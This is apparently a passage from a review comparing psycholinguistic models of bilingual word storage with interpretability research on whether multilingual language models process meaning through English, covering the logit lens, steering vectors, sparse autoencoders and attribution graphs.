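Oppenheim and colleagues obtained the code and found that the disconnection was incomplete. It removed the links from English words to Chinese words, but "huo che" still received its usual input and Chinese words could still activate English ones. The removed links had never developed, because the Chinese words received an input of 15 and a word had to exceed 20 to gain any links. Removing them therefore changed nothing, and the advantage of "ham" over "apple" had a Cohen's *d* (the difference in means divided by the standard deviation) of 0.37 both before and after.

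When Oppenheim and colleagues cut the links in both directions and stopped giving "huo che" its extra input, *d* fell to 0.046, about an eighth of its former size. "Ham" was only about 3% more active than "apple". They argue that a difference this small could hardly have produced an effect that several experiments replicated, or an effect half as large as that of meaning.

They also object that the simulation cannot unlearn links. In most learning systems, links that serve no purpose weaken, and a link between "train" and "ham" is no use to someone speaking English. If contact with Chinese kept renewing the link, Chinese would have to be active much of the time, which Costa and colleagues wanted to avoid assuming. The simulation also leaves out meaning, although Thierry and Wu asked participants to judge meaning. A learner often meets "ham" near "cheese" and "toast", and those links should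 soon outweigh any link to "train".

These criticisms weaken the simulation more than the idea behind it. The value of *d* depends on how much random noise the programmers added, so nobody can convert 0.046 into microvolts, and another simulation might retain stronger links. But the objection about unlearning would apply to any version, and it makes live activation of Chinese the more likely explanation of Thierry and Wu's result. Costa and colleagues responded to these criticisms in *Does Bilingualism Alter Lexical Structure?* (2019).

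In 2016, Costa and colleagues knew of no demonstration that L2 has an effect while people read L1. Yang, Zhang and Jiang (2021), in *Bilingual Brains Learn to Use L2 Alliterations Covertly like Poets*, have since reported that advanced learners of English show a changed N400 to pairs of Chinese words whose English translations begin with the same sound. This finding fits both explanations, because Costa and colleagues had allowed that learning a second language might also reorganise the first.

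### The dispute over the Revised Hierarchical Model

In 2010, Brysbaert and Duyck raised five objections to the Revised Hierarchical Model, two of them based on evidence that both languages are active at once. They saw little evidence that bilinguals store the words of their two languages separately or can activate one language without the other. They also argued that links through which translation equivalents activate each other would probably hinder reading. If "room" always strongly activated Dutch "kamer", the two words would compete while the reader was trying to identify "room".

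Their remaining objections were that L2 words have stronger links to concepts than the model allows, and that a single concept store does not distinguish features of meaning that belong to one language from those common to both. Some of the evidence for strong links comes from number words. Duyck and Brysbaert reported in 2004 that bilinguals take longer to translate words for larger numbers than for smaller ones, in both directions, even when their L2 is clearly the weaker language. If translation into L1 relied on a direct link between words, the size of the number should make no difference.

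In their reply to Kroll and colleagues, Brysbaert and colleagues quoted the claim that the model "is fundamentally a model of word production" and said it had surprised them. In their citation count of 166 experimental articles, they also recorded how often each feature of the model was supported.

| Feature of the model | Articles | Support | Evidence against | Mention only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
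| L1 and L2 work differently | 64 | 29 | 25 | 10 |
| Change with proficiency | 30 | 19 | 1 | 10 |
| Shared concepts | 13 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| One language active without the other | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

A count like this gives a small experiment the same weight as a large one. It also leaves out 36 papers by participants in the dispute and 56 that Brysbaert and colleagues could not obtain. Still, it shows that researchers seldom reported evidence against shared concepts or against a change with proficiency, but split almost evenly on the difference between L1 and L2, the model's best-known prediction. The reply about production cannot fully explain that split, because translating a word aloud is a production task.

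### Newer evidence on proficiency and direction

An earlier experiment with Chinese-English bilinguals had suggested that proficient bilinguals might activate a word's translation without needing it to understand the word. Participants judged whether a Chinese word was the correct translation of an English one. Wrong answers close in meaning changed the N400, a brain signal, while wrong answers that resembled the correct translation changed only a later signal, 500 to 700 milliseconds after the word appeared. The translation seemed to become active after participants had already understood the English word.

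In *Are Translation Equivalents Always Activated When Bilinguals Perform a Task* (2023), Ferré, Obrador and Demestre tested whether the task itself might be responsible. Their participants were Catalan-Spanish bilinguals who had known both languages since early childhood and used them about equally. In one condition, a Catalan word such as "fang" ("mud") came before Spanish "burro" ("donkey"), which resembles "barro", the Spanish for "mud". People who had to decide whether "burro" was the correct translation had more trouble rejecting it than an unrelated word. Those who only had to decide whether "burro" was a Spanish word showed no effect of the resemblance in their responses or brain potentials.

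Related meanings affected responses in both tasks. "Cavall" ("horse") made it harder to reject "burro" as its translation and easier to accept "burro" as a word. The Catalan words therefore activated their meanings in both tasks, but their Spanish translations had an effect only when people were comparing translations. This fits the Revised Hierarchical Model, in which proficient speakers go directly from L2 words to concepts.

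The result with Catalan-Spanish bilinguals is harder to reconcile with the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, whose participants also only had to recognise words but showed an effect of hidden Chinese repetitions. The Catalan-Spanish bilinguals had grown up with both languages, while many Chinese students learn English at school through Chinese. Perhaps only people who learned a language through translation continue to activate translations when the task doesn't require it, but none of these experiments compares both kinds of learner on the same task.

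Two experiments from 2026 again compared the two directions of translation, as Kroll and Stewart had. Kawai and colleagues had 33 Japanese students with intermediate English translate words in both directions, pressing a key as soon as they knew the answer and then typing it. For familiar words such as "car", they took 1.54 seconds on average and got 90% right when translating into Japanese, compared with 1.71 seconds and 73% into English. Kroll and Stewart's model predicts this difference. For unfamiliar words such as "shareholder", they took 2.30 seconds into Japanese and 2.09 into English, but the difference was not significant.

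The paper's discussion attributes the slower translation into English to unfamiliar words, but in the measurements, translation into English was slower only for familiar words. The times for unfamiliar words mean little anyway, because each student saw 15 of them in each direction and translated about a fifth correctly, so each average is based on about three correct answers per student.

Kawai and colleagues also measured blood oxygen at the front of the brain and found no effect of translation direction. In their earlier study, advanced learners showed such an effect for unfamiliar words, but elementary learners did not. They suggest that the difference between directions may be small in beginners, larger in advanced learners facing difficult words, and small again when the words are easy. If so, the difference would not simply shrink as proficiency grows. However, this suggestion relies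 on comparing brain activity across separate studies, and the students' response times differed by direction even though their brain activity did not.

In *The effect of representational preference on second language lexical access*, Yang, Chang and colleagues (2026) taught Chinese students ten unfamiliar English words, each with its Chinese translation and a picture. A few minutes later, the students saw one word and then another, and judged whether the second was the correct translation of the first. They responded faster when the Chinese word came first, even though new words just studied alongside their translations should be the clearest case of a strong link from L2 to L1. The researchers had divided the students into three groups by whether they relied more on words, more on pictures or on both, and the advantage was between 59 and 100 milliseconds in each group.

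The groups differed on ten familiar words. Students who relied on words translated 57 milliseconds faster from Chinese to English, those who relied on pictures translated 15 milliseconds faster from English to Chinese, and the rest showed no significant difference between directions. The groups had similar English proficiency, so proficiency alone does not explain the pattern. However, the statistics appear to treat each student's two directions as independent measurements, which makes the comparison between groups less certain.

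These students also never had to produce a translation. The hard part of translating into L2 is finding a seldom-used word, and in the judgement task the student is given that word. When the familiar Chinese word comes first, the student can understand it immediately and then only has to recognise the English one. The result is a poor test of Kroll and Stewart's claim about speech, but it shows that changing the task can reverse which direction is faster.

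### Response times and the format of a shared store

Suppose a bilingual recognises "flower" 40 milliseconds faster after seeing "花". Any of four arrangements could produce this effect, given connections of suitable strength. The two words might lead to one concept, to two partly overlapping sets of features, or to two separate concepts with a strong link between them, or the words might be linked directly, bypassing meaning. The simulation by Costa and colleagues produces priming between words without containing any concepts.

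The size of an effect does not show how much two languages share, because it depends on how long the prime stays on the screen, how common the words are and what the person has to decide. For example, the same homographs slowed Dutch readers in one task and helped them in another, although the words' meanings had not changed. The psychologist John Anderson argued in 1978 that behaviour alone cannot determine the format of a mental representation, because different formats can lead to the same responses when combined with different processes.

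If bilinguals take longer to translate larger numbers, translation involves information about quantity. But this pattern wouldn't show whether they have one store of quantities for both languages or a separate store for each, because two stores organised in the same way would also produce it.

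## Decoding the middle layers: signs of English in non-English processing

Researchers can record a language model's latents directly instead of inferring its internal states from response times, but they still need a way to interpret thousands of numbers. Many studies of multilingual models use the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist described in 2020.

### How the logit lens works

The logit lens applies a model's final output step, multiplication by the unembedding matrix *U* followed by softmax, to a latent from an earlier layer. If $u_t$ is the row of *U* for token *t*, the lens gives that token, after layer *j*, the probability

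$$P_j(t) = \frac{e^{u_t \cdot h_n^{(j)}}}{\sum_s e^{u_s \cdot h_n^{(j)}}}$$

where *n* is the last position in the prompt. The result is the prediction the model would make if it skipped the remaining layers.

Suppose a toy model has latents of only three numbers and a vocabulary of three tokens, with these rows in *U*:

- "flower": (2, 1, 0)
- "花": (2, −1, 0)
- "invoice": (−2, 1, 0)

The first number separates flowers from invoices, and the second separates English from Chinese. The third is 0 for every token. If the latent after a middle layer is (1, 0.5, 3), the score for "flower" is 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 3 = 2.5. The scores for "花" and "invoice" are 1.5 and −1.5. Suppose the later layers then change the latent to (1, −1.5, 0).

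| Latent | "flower" | "花" | "invoice" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer: (1, 0.5, 3) | 72% | 27% | 1% |
| Last layer: (1, −1.5, 0) | 5% | 95% | under 1% |

The toy model outputs "花", but the lens decodes its middle layer as "flower". The 3 at the end of the first latent doesn't affect these percentages. Later layers could still use it, for instance if it recorded that the answer should be in Chinese.

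### English on the way from French to Chinese

The lens gives probabilities for tokens, and a token doesn't always belong to one language. The token "an", for example, is common in English, French and German. Wendler and colleagues therefore searched Llama-2's vocabulary for Chinese words that were single tokens and had single-token English translations. They found 139, mostly nouns. They translated these into German, French and Russian and dropped any word that began with the same token as its English equivalent, which left 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words.

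They used the words in three tasks. One was translation, for example from "fleur" to "花". In the repetition task, the prompt gave four words, each followed by itself, and then a fifth for the model to repeat. In the cloze task, the model had to supply a missing word from a description, for example of something that grows in gardens and is often given as a gift. Each repetition or cloze prompt used only one language.

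The Chinese translation and cloze tasks gave similar results in all three sizes of Llama-2. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent had any noticeable probability. Around the middle, the probability of the English word rose sharply and then declined, while that of the Chinese word rose slowly at first and then sharply in the last five layers. The English word became more probable even when the prompt was entirely in Chinese and asked for a Chinese word.

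When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, the probability of Chinese rose alongside that of English. In the other languages, English still tended to rise first, although copying a word does not require knowing its meaning. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the model may need to process meaning to recognise that the task is copying. They also point to tokenization as a possible factor, since all their Chinese words were single tokens and many words in the other languages were not.

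The 70-billion-parameter model went through three phases when translating into Chinese. The phases differ in their language probabilities and in two other measurements, entropy and token energy. Entropy measures how evenly the lens spreads probability over the vocabulary. An entropy of *b* bits corresponds to a choice among 2<sup>*b*</sup> equally likely tokens. Token energy measures how much of the latent is relevant to predicting the next token.

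| Layers | Entropy | Token energy | Language ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | neither |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises to 30% | Chinese |

An entropy of 14 bits corresponds to about 16,000 equally likely tokens, half of Llama-2's vocabulary, so the lens shows almost no prediction in the first 40 layers. In the English phase, entropy falls to the equivalent of two to four equally likely tokens.

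### Token energy and the concept space

In the toy model, the third number in the latent had no effect on the scores. Real latents also point partly in directions that matter little for the next token, and token energy puts a figure on this. If $\hat{U}$ is the matrix *U* with every row scaled to length one, and *v* is the number of tokens, then

$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\frac{1}{v}\,\lVert \hat{U}h \rVert^2 / \lVert h \rVert^2}{\frac{1}{v^2}\,\lVert \hat{U}\hat{U}^{\top} \rVert_F^2}$$

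The numerator is the average squared cosine of the angle between the latent and each token's row, and the denominator is the same average for pairs of tokens. A latent therefore has high energy if it lies as close to the tokens as they lie to one another. In the toy model, energy rises from 31% in the middle layer to 84% in the last, mainly because the unused third number drops to zero.

The energy of Llama-2's latents stayed at about 20% until around layer 70 and rose only when Chinese replaced English. If the model had translated "fleur" into the English word "flower" and then started again from that word, energy should have been high during the English phase, because the latents would have resembled those from which it outputs a word. Wendler and colleagues infer that the middle layers work in a "concept space", where a latent represents the idea of a flower together with context and information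 about the required language. Because the model learned mostly from English, this representation lies closer to the token "flower" than to "花". In their view, English is a pivot only in a semantic sense, and the last layers turn the concept into a Chinese word and discard information no longer needed for the prediction.

Low energy shows that most of the latent has little to do with the next token, but not what that part of the latent represents. The measurement is compatible with a concept space biased towards English, and it makes a plain word-for-word translation less likely. The latent could still include an English word, since one that combined "flower" with a large amount of context would also have low energy.

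### Whole sentences

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) used a more typical task than producing a single noun after four solved examples. They had four models continue sentences freely in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. For every word a model generated, they checked whether the lens showed its English equivalent in earlier layers.

Llama-3.1-70B, for example, continued a French sentence about a boat sailing smoothly with the words for "water", "lake" and "sun". All three appeared in English first, but the grammatical words "du" and "le" did not. Across 720 sentences per model, nouns and verbs often appeared in English first. Prepositions, determiners and conjunctions seldom did, at least in Llama-3.1 and Aya-23, a model from Cohere trained on 23 languages. Schut and colleagues conclude that models use a space close to English to choose the words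 that carry meaning, and handle grammatical words in the language of the text.

The method may explain part of this difference between word classes. French "du" can correspond to "of the", "some", or nothing in English, so a search for its English equivalent is less likely to find a match than a search for "lake".

Schut and colleagues also saw "growing" in the latents several tokens before Llama-3.1 produced the Dutch word "kweken" ("grow"), and suggested that the model may plan words ahead in English. But the prompt, "Ze telen hun eigen" ("They grow their own"), already contained another Dutch verb for growing, so the latents may have carried the meaning of "telen".

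When a word is spelled the same in both languages, like "water" in Dutch and English, it is impossible to tell from the word whether a model went through English. Mandarin avoids this problem because it shares no spellings with English. For each model, the table compares the share of generated Mandarin words that appeared in English first with two of the model's properties. The token counts come from the 64 Mandarin words in the researchers' vocabulary list.

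| Model | Main training languages | Mandarin words that are one token | Generated words that appeared in English first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 1 | 50 of 64 | 71% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 5 | 0 of 64 | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8 | 35 of 64 | 55% |
| Aya-23-35B | 23 | 47 of 64 | 41% |

English appeared more often the fewer languages a model was mainly trained on. Tokenization does not show the same pattern. Gemma has single tokens for more of the Mandarin words than Aya does, yet English came first much more often in Gemma. The training languages are a plausible explanation, but this is not established because the comparison covers only four models, which also differ in size and design.

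### Steering with English

Schut and colleagues also changed the latents to see whether English had an effect on the output. They used steering vectors, which push a model towards a topic. To make one for love, a researcher subtracts the latent for "hate" from the latent for "love". Adding the resulting vector *v* to later latents, multiplied by a strength $\gamma$, makes the model more likely to write about love:

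$$h \leftarrow h + \gamma v$$

They made such vectors from sentences in each language and combined them with a second vector that encouraged the model to write in the required language. They counted the steering as successful if the model wrote a coherent sentence containing the target word. Vectors made from English sentences worked best, even better than vectors made from the language the model was writing in.

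The researchers argue that if the concept space were universal, vectors from every language should work about equally well, and they present the English vectors' advantage as evidence against Wendler and colleagues. However, Wendler and colleagues described a shared space that leans towards English, which would also favour English vectors. Another possible explanation is that the models have read so much English that English sentences give a cleaner estimate of a direction common to all languages. The steering vectors for one topic pointed in fairly similar directions across languages, especially in the early middle layers, though each also had a language-specific component.

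A further experiment blended the latents for the same prompt in two languages, such as "the capital of Canada is" in English and in Dutch. The models still tended to give the right capital, and changing the blend mostly changed the language of the answer. With blends of German and English, Llama-3.1-70B leaned towards answering in English. These results also fit the idea that the models represent a fact in a form shared across languages, with a bias towards English.

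Schut and colleagues offer two ways to reconcile the findings. A model might encode a concept in a form common to all languages but use a different, more English form when it generates text. Or the tasks might differ too much to compare, because "fleur" has one correct translation while a sentence about a boat can continue in many ways.

### Models with other dominant languages

If English comes first because it dominates the training text, a different dominant language should take its place. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested this with three 13-billion-parameter models. Llama-2 was trained on hardly any Japanese. Swallow is Llama-2 trained on another 100 billion tokens, 90% of them Japanese. LLM-jp was trained from the beginning on equal amounts of English and Japanese.

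The researchers prepared 166 words and phrases in English, French, Japanese and Chinese. Many of these take several tokens, so the researchers multiplied the lens probabilities of the successive tokens. When the answer was Japanese, Llama-2 went through English as before. Swallow mixed English and Japanese in its middle layers. In LLM-jp, English was almost absent from the Japanese repetition and cloze tasks.

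About 1.8 trillion of Llama-2's original two trillion training tokens were English, so even after the Japanese training, Swallow's total training data contained roughly twenty times as much English as Japanese. The latest training evidently influenced Swallow's result more than that ratio would lead us to expect.

Neither French nor Chinese was a dominant language in any of the three models. LLM-jp's middle layers gave more probability to English than to Japanese when the model had to produce French, and more to Japanese than to English when it had to produce Chinese. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the model uses whichever of its two main languages is closer to the target language.

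Shared characters may explain part of the Japanese preference. The researchers chose Chinese and Japanese words with different written forms, but the words for "principle", "原则" in Chinese and "原則" in Japanese, share their first character. A model that is about to write the Chinese word therefore assigns some probability to the Japanese one. Swallow also did not fit the pattern, because when it translated between French and Chinese, Japanese was more probable if the target was French.

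The team also tried questions whose answers vary between cultures, such as the month the school year starts in Japan (April). They report that the middle layers tended to give answers that fit the culture of the internal language, and that later layers moved towards the culture of the target language. The set of questions was small, but the results suggest that the lean towards one language can involve more than vocabulary.

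Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025), in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, compared the 8-billion-parameter Aya-23, which has a wider mix of languages, with Llama-3.1-8B and Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B, a version of Llama-2 adapted to Chinese. They tracked 13 languages during translation. When Aya-23 translated from English into Chinese, several languages gained probability in layers 20 to 27, including Japanese, which was neither the source nor the target. Llama-3.1 showed mostly English until the final layers, and Chinese-LLaMA-2 showed mostly Chinese.

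English was still the most probable language in Aya-23's middle layers, but the word to be translated in this example was in English, so this is weak evidence that the model uses English as a pivot. Across all 54 translation tasks, being the output language significantly changed a language's internal probability for 12 of the 13 languages, while being the input language did so for 7. The decoded words therefore depend more on the output language than on the input language.

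### Work on newer models

Researchers in 2026 still found English in the middle layers, to varying degrees. *OpenSeal* (2026) describes two 7-billion-parameter models built for Southeast Asian languages, one trained only on translated texts and the other on ordinary multilingual text. Both showed an English phase around layer 24 when completing Chinese sentences, at checkpoints throughout training. English was weaker in the model trained on multilingual text, particularly in layers 30 and 31. Training on translated texts apparently reduced the English phase less than training on more text in other languages.

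*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) compares models that write out their reasoning before answering. On science, mathematics and programming problems, Alibaba's Qwen-3 moved towards English tokens at an earlier layer than two models adapted to Japanese. The paper treats this as suggestive, because the lens does not show what caused the difference.

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, used an intervention as well as the lens. They looked for passages that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another. They copied the latent at the last position of the successful prompt into the failing one, one layer at a time. They then compared the effect of a latent from the same passage with that of a latent from an unrelated passage. If both latents have the same effect, that effect cannot come from the passage's content.

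In Google's Gemma 3 4B, when the successful prompt asked for English, copying its latent at layer 16 raised the output's similarity to the English reference translation by 28.5 points on a measure of overlapping characters and words, whether or not the latent came from the right passage. Latents from the right passage did better only from layer 17 onward. The same two steps appeared at layers 18 and 19 in Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B and at layers 13 and 14 in Llama-3.1-8B, though Llama's change was more gradual. When the successful prompt asked for another language, the switch mostly came later, around layers 22 to 24 in Gemma.

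Qian and Scherrer call the early signal an English default, but the prompts that supplied it had asked for English, so this experiment does not show that the model would prefer English unasked. It does show that a signal for English can take effect before any signal specific to the content. Some of the English that the lens finds may therefore come from a general preference for English words, in addition to any closeness between a concept and its English name. Similarly, Wendler and colleagues found that during translation from German to Chinese, the latents passed near a cluster of English words before they reached the Chinese ones.

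### How far to trust the lens

As the toy model shows, the lens's main weakness is that it picks up only the part of a latent that lies along the directions of output tokens. In Llama-2's middle layers, that was the smaller part. The rest can still be important. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tests function vectors. Researchers extract such a vector from a model's activity on examples of a task, and adding it to the model's latents makes the model perform that task. In one case, a function vector made a Llama model name a country's capital correctly 88% of the time, but the lens had the right capital among its ten most probable tokens only 5.6% of the time. Likewise, in a layer where the lens shows only English, the model could be using a concept in a form common to all languages, or even in a Chinese form.

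The lens is least reliable in early layers, because training never prepares their latents for the output step. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that the lens's top predictions in these layers are mostly uncommon tokens, probably because the vocabulary contains so many of them. English may therefore play a part in the first half of Llama-2 even though the lens shows none there.

A word is also easier to detect if it is a single token. If a language splits its words into pieces, the lens may show a fragment that could begin many words in several languages. English words are usually single tokens, which gives English an advantage. Wendler and colleagues removed this advantage for their Chinese words and still found an English phase in the translation and cloze tasks, so tokenization cannot be the whole explanation. For languages written in other scripts, *The Latin Substrate* (2026)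 reports pieces of romanised words, spelled in the Latin alphabet, in the last ten layers. A researcher who sorts tokens by script could mistake these pieces for English.

Even a clearly English word in the middle layers may not affect the model's output. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks highest at layer 10. "Flower" could then appear at layer 10 without contributing to "花".

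Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, tested how much the choice of method matters by applying three methods to the same latents:

- the ordinary logit lens;
- the tuned lens, which first passes each latent through an adjustment trained to predict the final latent;
- a statistical model of where latents lie, which fits one cluster to each language and estimates which cluster a new latent belongs to.

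One study tested several models on exam questions in ten languages other than English. In the second half of the layers, the ordinary lens assigned much more probability to English than the other two methods, which favoured the language of the question. The gap between the ordinary lens and the cluster method was especially large for models with moderate multilingual ability, such as Llama-3.1. It was smaller for Apertus, the most multilingual family tested, where both methods found little English.

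None of the three methods is neutral. Training a tuned lens to reproduce the model's final prediction pulls its readings towards the output language. Wendler and colleagues decided against using one because it might erase the detour through English they were looking for. The clusters come from latents recorded while the model reads text in each language, so they may favour the input language as long as any trace of it remains. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has an independent record of a model's internal language that could show which method is right.

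The amount of English in a single model is therefore uncertain, but comparisons between models are more informative. Bayazit and colleagues repeated the translation task without English as a source or target, summing the probabilities of all tokens that could begin the right word. English remained strong in Llama-2, was weaker in Aya-23 and was weaker still in Apertus. If the lens produced English by itself, it should have done so in all three. The models' different vocabularies could account for some of the difference, but the order agrees with the findings of both Schut and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues.

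### Compared with reaching meaning through L1

The English phase can be compared to the Revised Hierarchical Model, in which a beginner who reads "fleur" activates the L1 word "flower" before the concept, but the two occur at different points. The beginner uses the L1 word to understand "fleur". Wendler and colleagues applied the lens at the end of the prompt, when the language model had already processed "fleur" and was about to produce a Chinese word. "Flower" appeared there as a candidate for the next word.

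The finding leaves open whether Llama-2 understands French through English, and looking at the latents for "fleur" itself would not easily settle it. At that position the lens decodes the model's prediction of what follows "fleur", which may be a closing quotation mark. It also decodes very little in the early layers, where the model would presumably work out the word's meaning.

A closer human parallel is picture naming under the word-association hypothesis, in which a speaker goes from the concept to the L1 word and then to the L2 word. The Chinese cloze task is similar because it supplies a description instead of a word to translate, and the English word appears before the Chinese one. On this reading, the model produces the Chinese word by way of the English one.

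Multilink, in which a concept activates words in both languages before a separate system selects one, allows a different interpretation. If common words are easier to activate, "flower" would be more active than "花" in a model trained mostly on English until the selection takes effect. The Chinese word would then be selected over the English word without depending on it. This explanation is close to what Wendler and colleagues propose, and it also fits the several languages that Trinley and colleagues found in Aya-23.

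Swallow is more like a person who learned a second language than Llama-2 is, because it was trained mainly on English and then on Japanese. LLM-jp is more like someone who grew up with two languages. Either language could appear in its middle layers, depending on the language it had to produce.

The hidden Chinese repetitions in Thierry and Wu's English word pairs offer another parallel, because the stronger language was detectable there too, even though the task didn't require it. But those repetitions changed how the brain responded to the next word, so they measurably affected later processing. A word that the lens decodes may have no such effect. To find out whether "花" depends on "flower", a researcher would have to remove the part of the latent that decodes as "flower" and check whether the model still produces "花".

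## Shared features and circuits found in language models

To remove "flower" from a latent and leave the rest in place, researchers need to divide the latent into meaningful parts. Single neurons rarely work as these parts, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) mentions a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore train a second network to break the latent down into features.

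### From latents to features

The simplest network of this kind is a sparse autoencoder. It learns a dictionary of directions $v_i$, one for each feature, and describes a latent *x* as a weighted sum of a few of them:

$$x = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + \epsilon(x)$$

Here *b* is a constant, $f_i(x)$ is the activity of feature *i*, and $\epsilon(x)$ is the reconstruction error. Training penalises both this error and feature activity, so most features are zero for any one latent.

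The toy model's middle latent was (1, 0.5, 3), and the logit lens could not detect the 3. Suppose a dictionary has the direction (1, 0, 0) for flowers, (0, 1, 0) for English and (0, 0, 1) for a request to answer in Chinese. The three activities are then 1, 0.5 and 3, so the request to answer in Chinese, which the lens missed, has its own feature. Real dictionaries have many more features than a latent has numbers, eight times as many in Brinkmann and colleagues' case. Researchers do not specify which properties the autoencoder should find. They label the features afterwards by reading the texts that activate them most.

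An autoencoder can show what a latent contains but not how the model computed it. All these models are transformers, networks in which each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored transcoders, which are wider networks that approximate a feed-forward network with only a few units active at a time.

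Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the latent at one layer and can write to the feed-forward output of that layer and all later ones:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

In these formulas, $x^{\ell}$ is the latent at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ lists the activities of that layer's features, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ approximates the feed-forward output. The matrices $W$ are learned, and JumpReLU sets any activity below a threshold to zero. A feature at layer 3 can add directly to the output of layer 10, so researchers have fewer steps to trace than if every layer used a new feature to pass on the same information.

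### How an attribution graph is built and pruned

Replacing all the feed-forward networks with the transcoder gives a replacement model that only approximates the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested their largest transcoder for an 18-layer model on prompts that the original had completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The replacement model predicted the same next token as the original for half of these prompts.

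To study one prompt, they correct the copy in two ways. They add the remaining error back at every layer, and they fix the attention patterns (how strongly each position draws on each earlier one) at their values in the original model's run. On that prompt, the corrected copy gives exactly the original output, although it may get there by different steps.

The attribution graph is a diagram of this corrected copy. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the errors and the candidate output tokens. An edge from node *s* to node *t* has the value

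$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of *s* and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight of the connection. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the edges into a feature simply add up. If a feature for "small" has an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature for "large", it contributes 2. Another feature that contributes −0.5 reduces the total to 1.5, and the "large" feature becomes active if 1.5 is above its threshold.

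Roughly a hundred features are active at each position, so even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. A pruning step keeps the nodes and edges with the most direct or indirect influence on the output. With the default settings, it removes about nine tenths of the nodes, and the share of the behaviour that the graph explains falls by 20%. The remaining graph often still has hundreds of nodes, which researchers group and label by hand. The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers test it by changing the same features in that model.

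### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Their transcoder had 30 million features. They gave the model the same sentence in English, French and Chinese, to be completed with the opposite of "small", "petit" or "小". Anthropic asked whether a separate "French Claude" and "Chinese Claude" run in parallel, which in Weinreich's terms would be a coordinate arrangement.

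The three graphs are very similar. Lindsey and colleagues divide the computation into an operand ("small"), an operation (finding the antonym) and a language. At the word "small", "petit" or "小", features in the early layers represent small size. At the end of the prompt, features in the middle layers respond when an antonym is about to follow. Through these, the small-size features activate features for saying "large", which are also common to the three languages. Features in the first few layers track the language, for instance by responding to an opening quotation mark in a French text. Together with the "large" features, they activate language-specific features in the late layers, and the model answers "grand" in French or "大" in Chinese.

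The groups that the researchers labelled multilingual contained 27 features. Twenty were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. Pruning removes features that are active but have little influence on the answer. The model therefore activated the same features in the three languages more consistently than it used them to answer. Neither number measures how much of the whole computation is shared, because the 27 exclude features that the researchers had assigned to a single language.

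#### Editing the operation and the operand

Lindsey and colleagues tested whether features from one language work in another. To change the operation from antonym to synonym, they suppressed the antonym features in each of the three antonym prompts and inserted synonym features taken from an English prompt that asked for a synonym of "small". Haiku then gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt. The features for saying "large" became less active, while features earlier in the computation did not change.

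The researchers had to make this edit unnaturally strong. They set the synonym features to six times their activity in the English prompt, and the answer began to change at about four times. The result shows that these features can control the operation in all three languages, but at their normal strength they may be only part of what controls it. The answer changed at about the same strength in each language. If French and Chinese relied mainly on their own antonym features, one would expect the English features to change the answer in those languages only at a higher strength.

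To change the operand, the researchers replaced the features for small size with features for heat, taken from an English prompt about "hot". Haiku then answered with the opposite of "hot" in the language of each prompt. A third edit changed only the language of the answer.

These results are strong evidence against separate circuits for each language. They are weaker evidence on whether the model uses concepts common to all languages or a form of Weinreich's subordinate arrangement, in which it processes French and Chinese through English. In either case, synonym features from an English prompt should work in French. Lindsey and colleagues call the features genuinely multilingual because they respond to text in many languages, but an English feature would also respond to French text if the model processed French through English. Lindsey and colleagues also find that English is privileged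 as the default output language, which is consistent with the lean towards English that Wendler and colleagues described.

#### What the graphs leave out

The step from "antonym" to "large" is missing from the graphs. This step seems to work by changing which earlier positions the model attends to, and the method takes the attention patterns as given. A graph can therefore show what information moved from "petit" to the end of the prompt, but not why the model moved it. The edits confirm that the antonym features matter to this step but do not explain how it works.

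Lindsey and colleagues also chose successful cases to publish, and they estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe the published cases as existence proofs. Their example of one antonym in three languages shows that a large model can share a circuit between languages, but broader surveys are needed to measure how often this happens.

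### Grammatical concepts in 23 languages

Brinkmann and colleagues covered far more languages, but they studied only one layer and did not trace circuits. They trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of two models with 8 billion parameters each: Llama-3, trained mostly on English, and the more multilingual Aya-23. They then looked for grammatical concepts such as number, gender and tense in sentences that linguists had annotated word by word, drawn from Aya-23's 23 training languages.

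The researchers trained a probe for each concept and language. A probe is a simple classifier, which here used the model's latents to predict, for example, whether a sentence contains a past-tense verb. They estimated how much each feature influenced the probe and kept the 32 most influential. They compared these sets between languages with the Jaccard index, which is the number of features two sets share divided by the number of distinct features in the two sets combined. If 21 of the 32 features for the French past tense are also among the 32 for German, the index is 21/43, or 49%.

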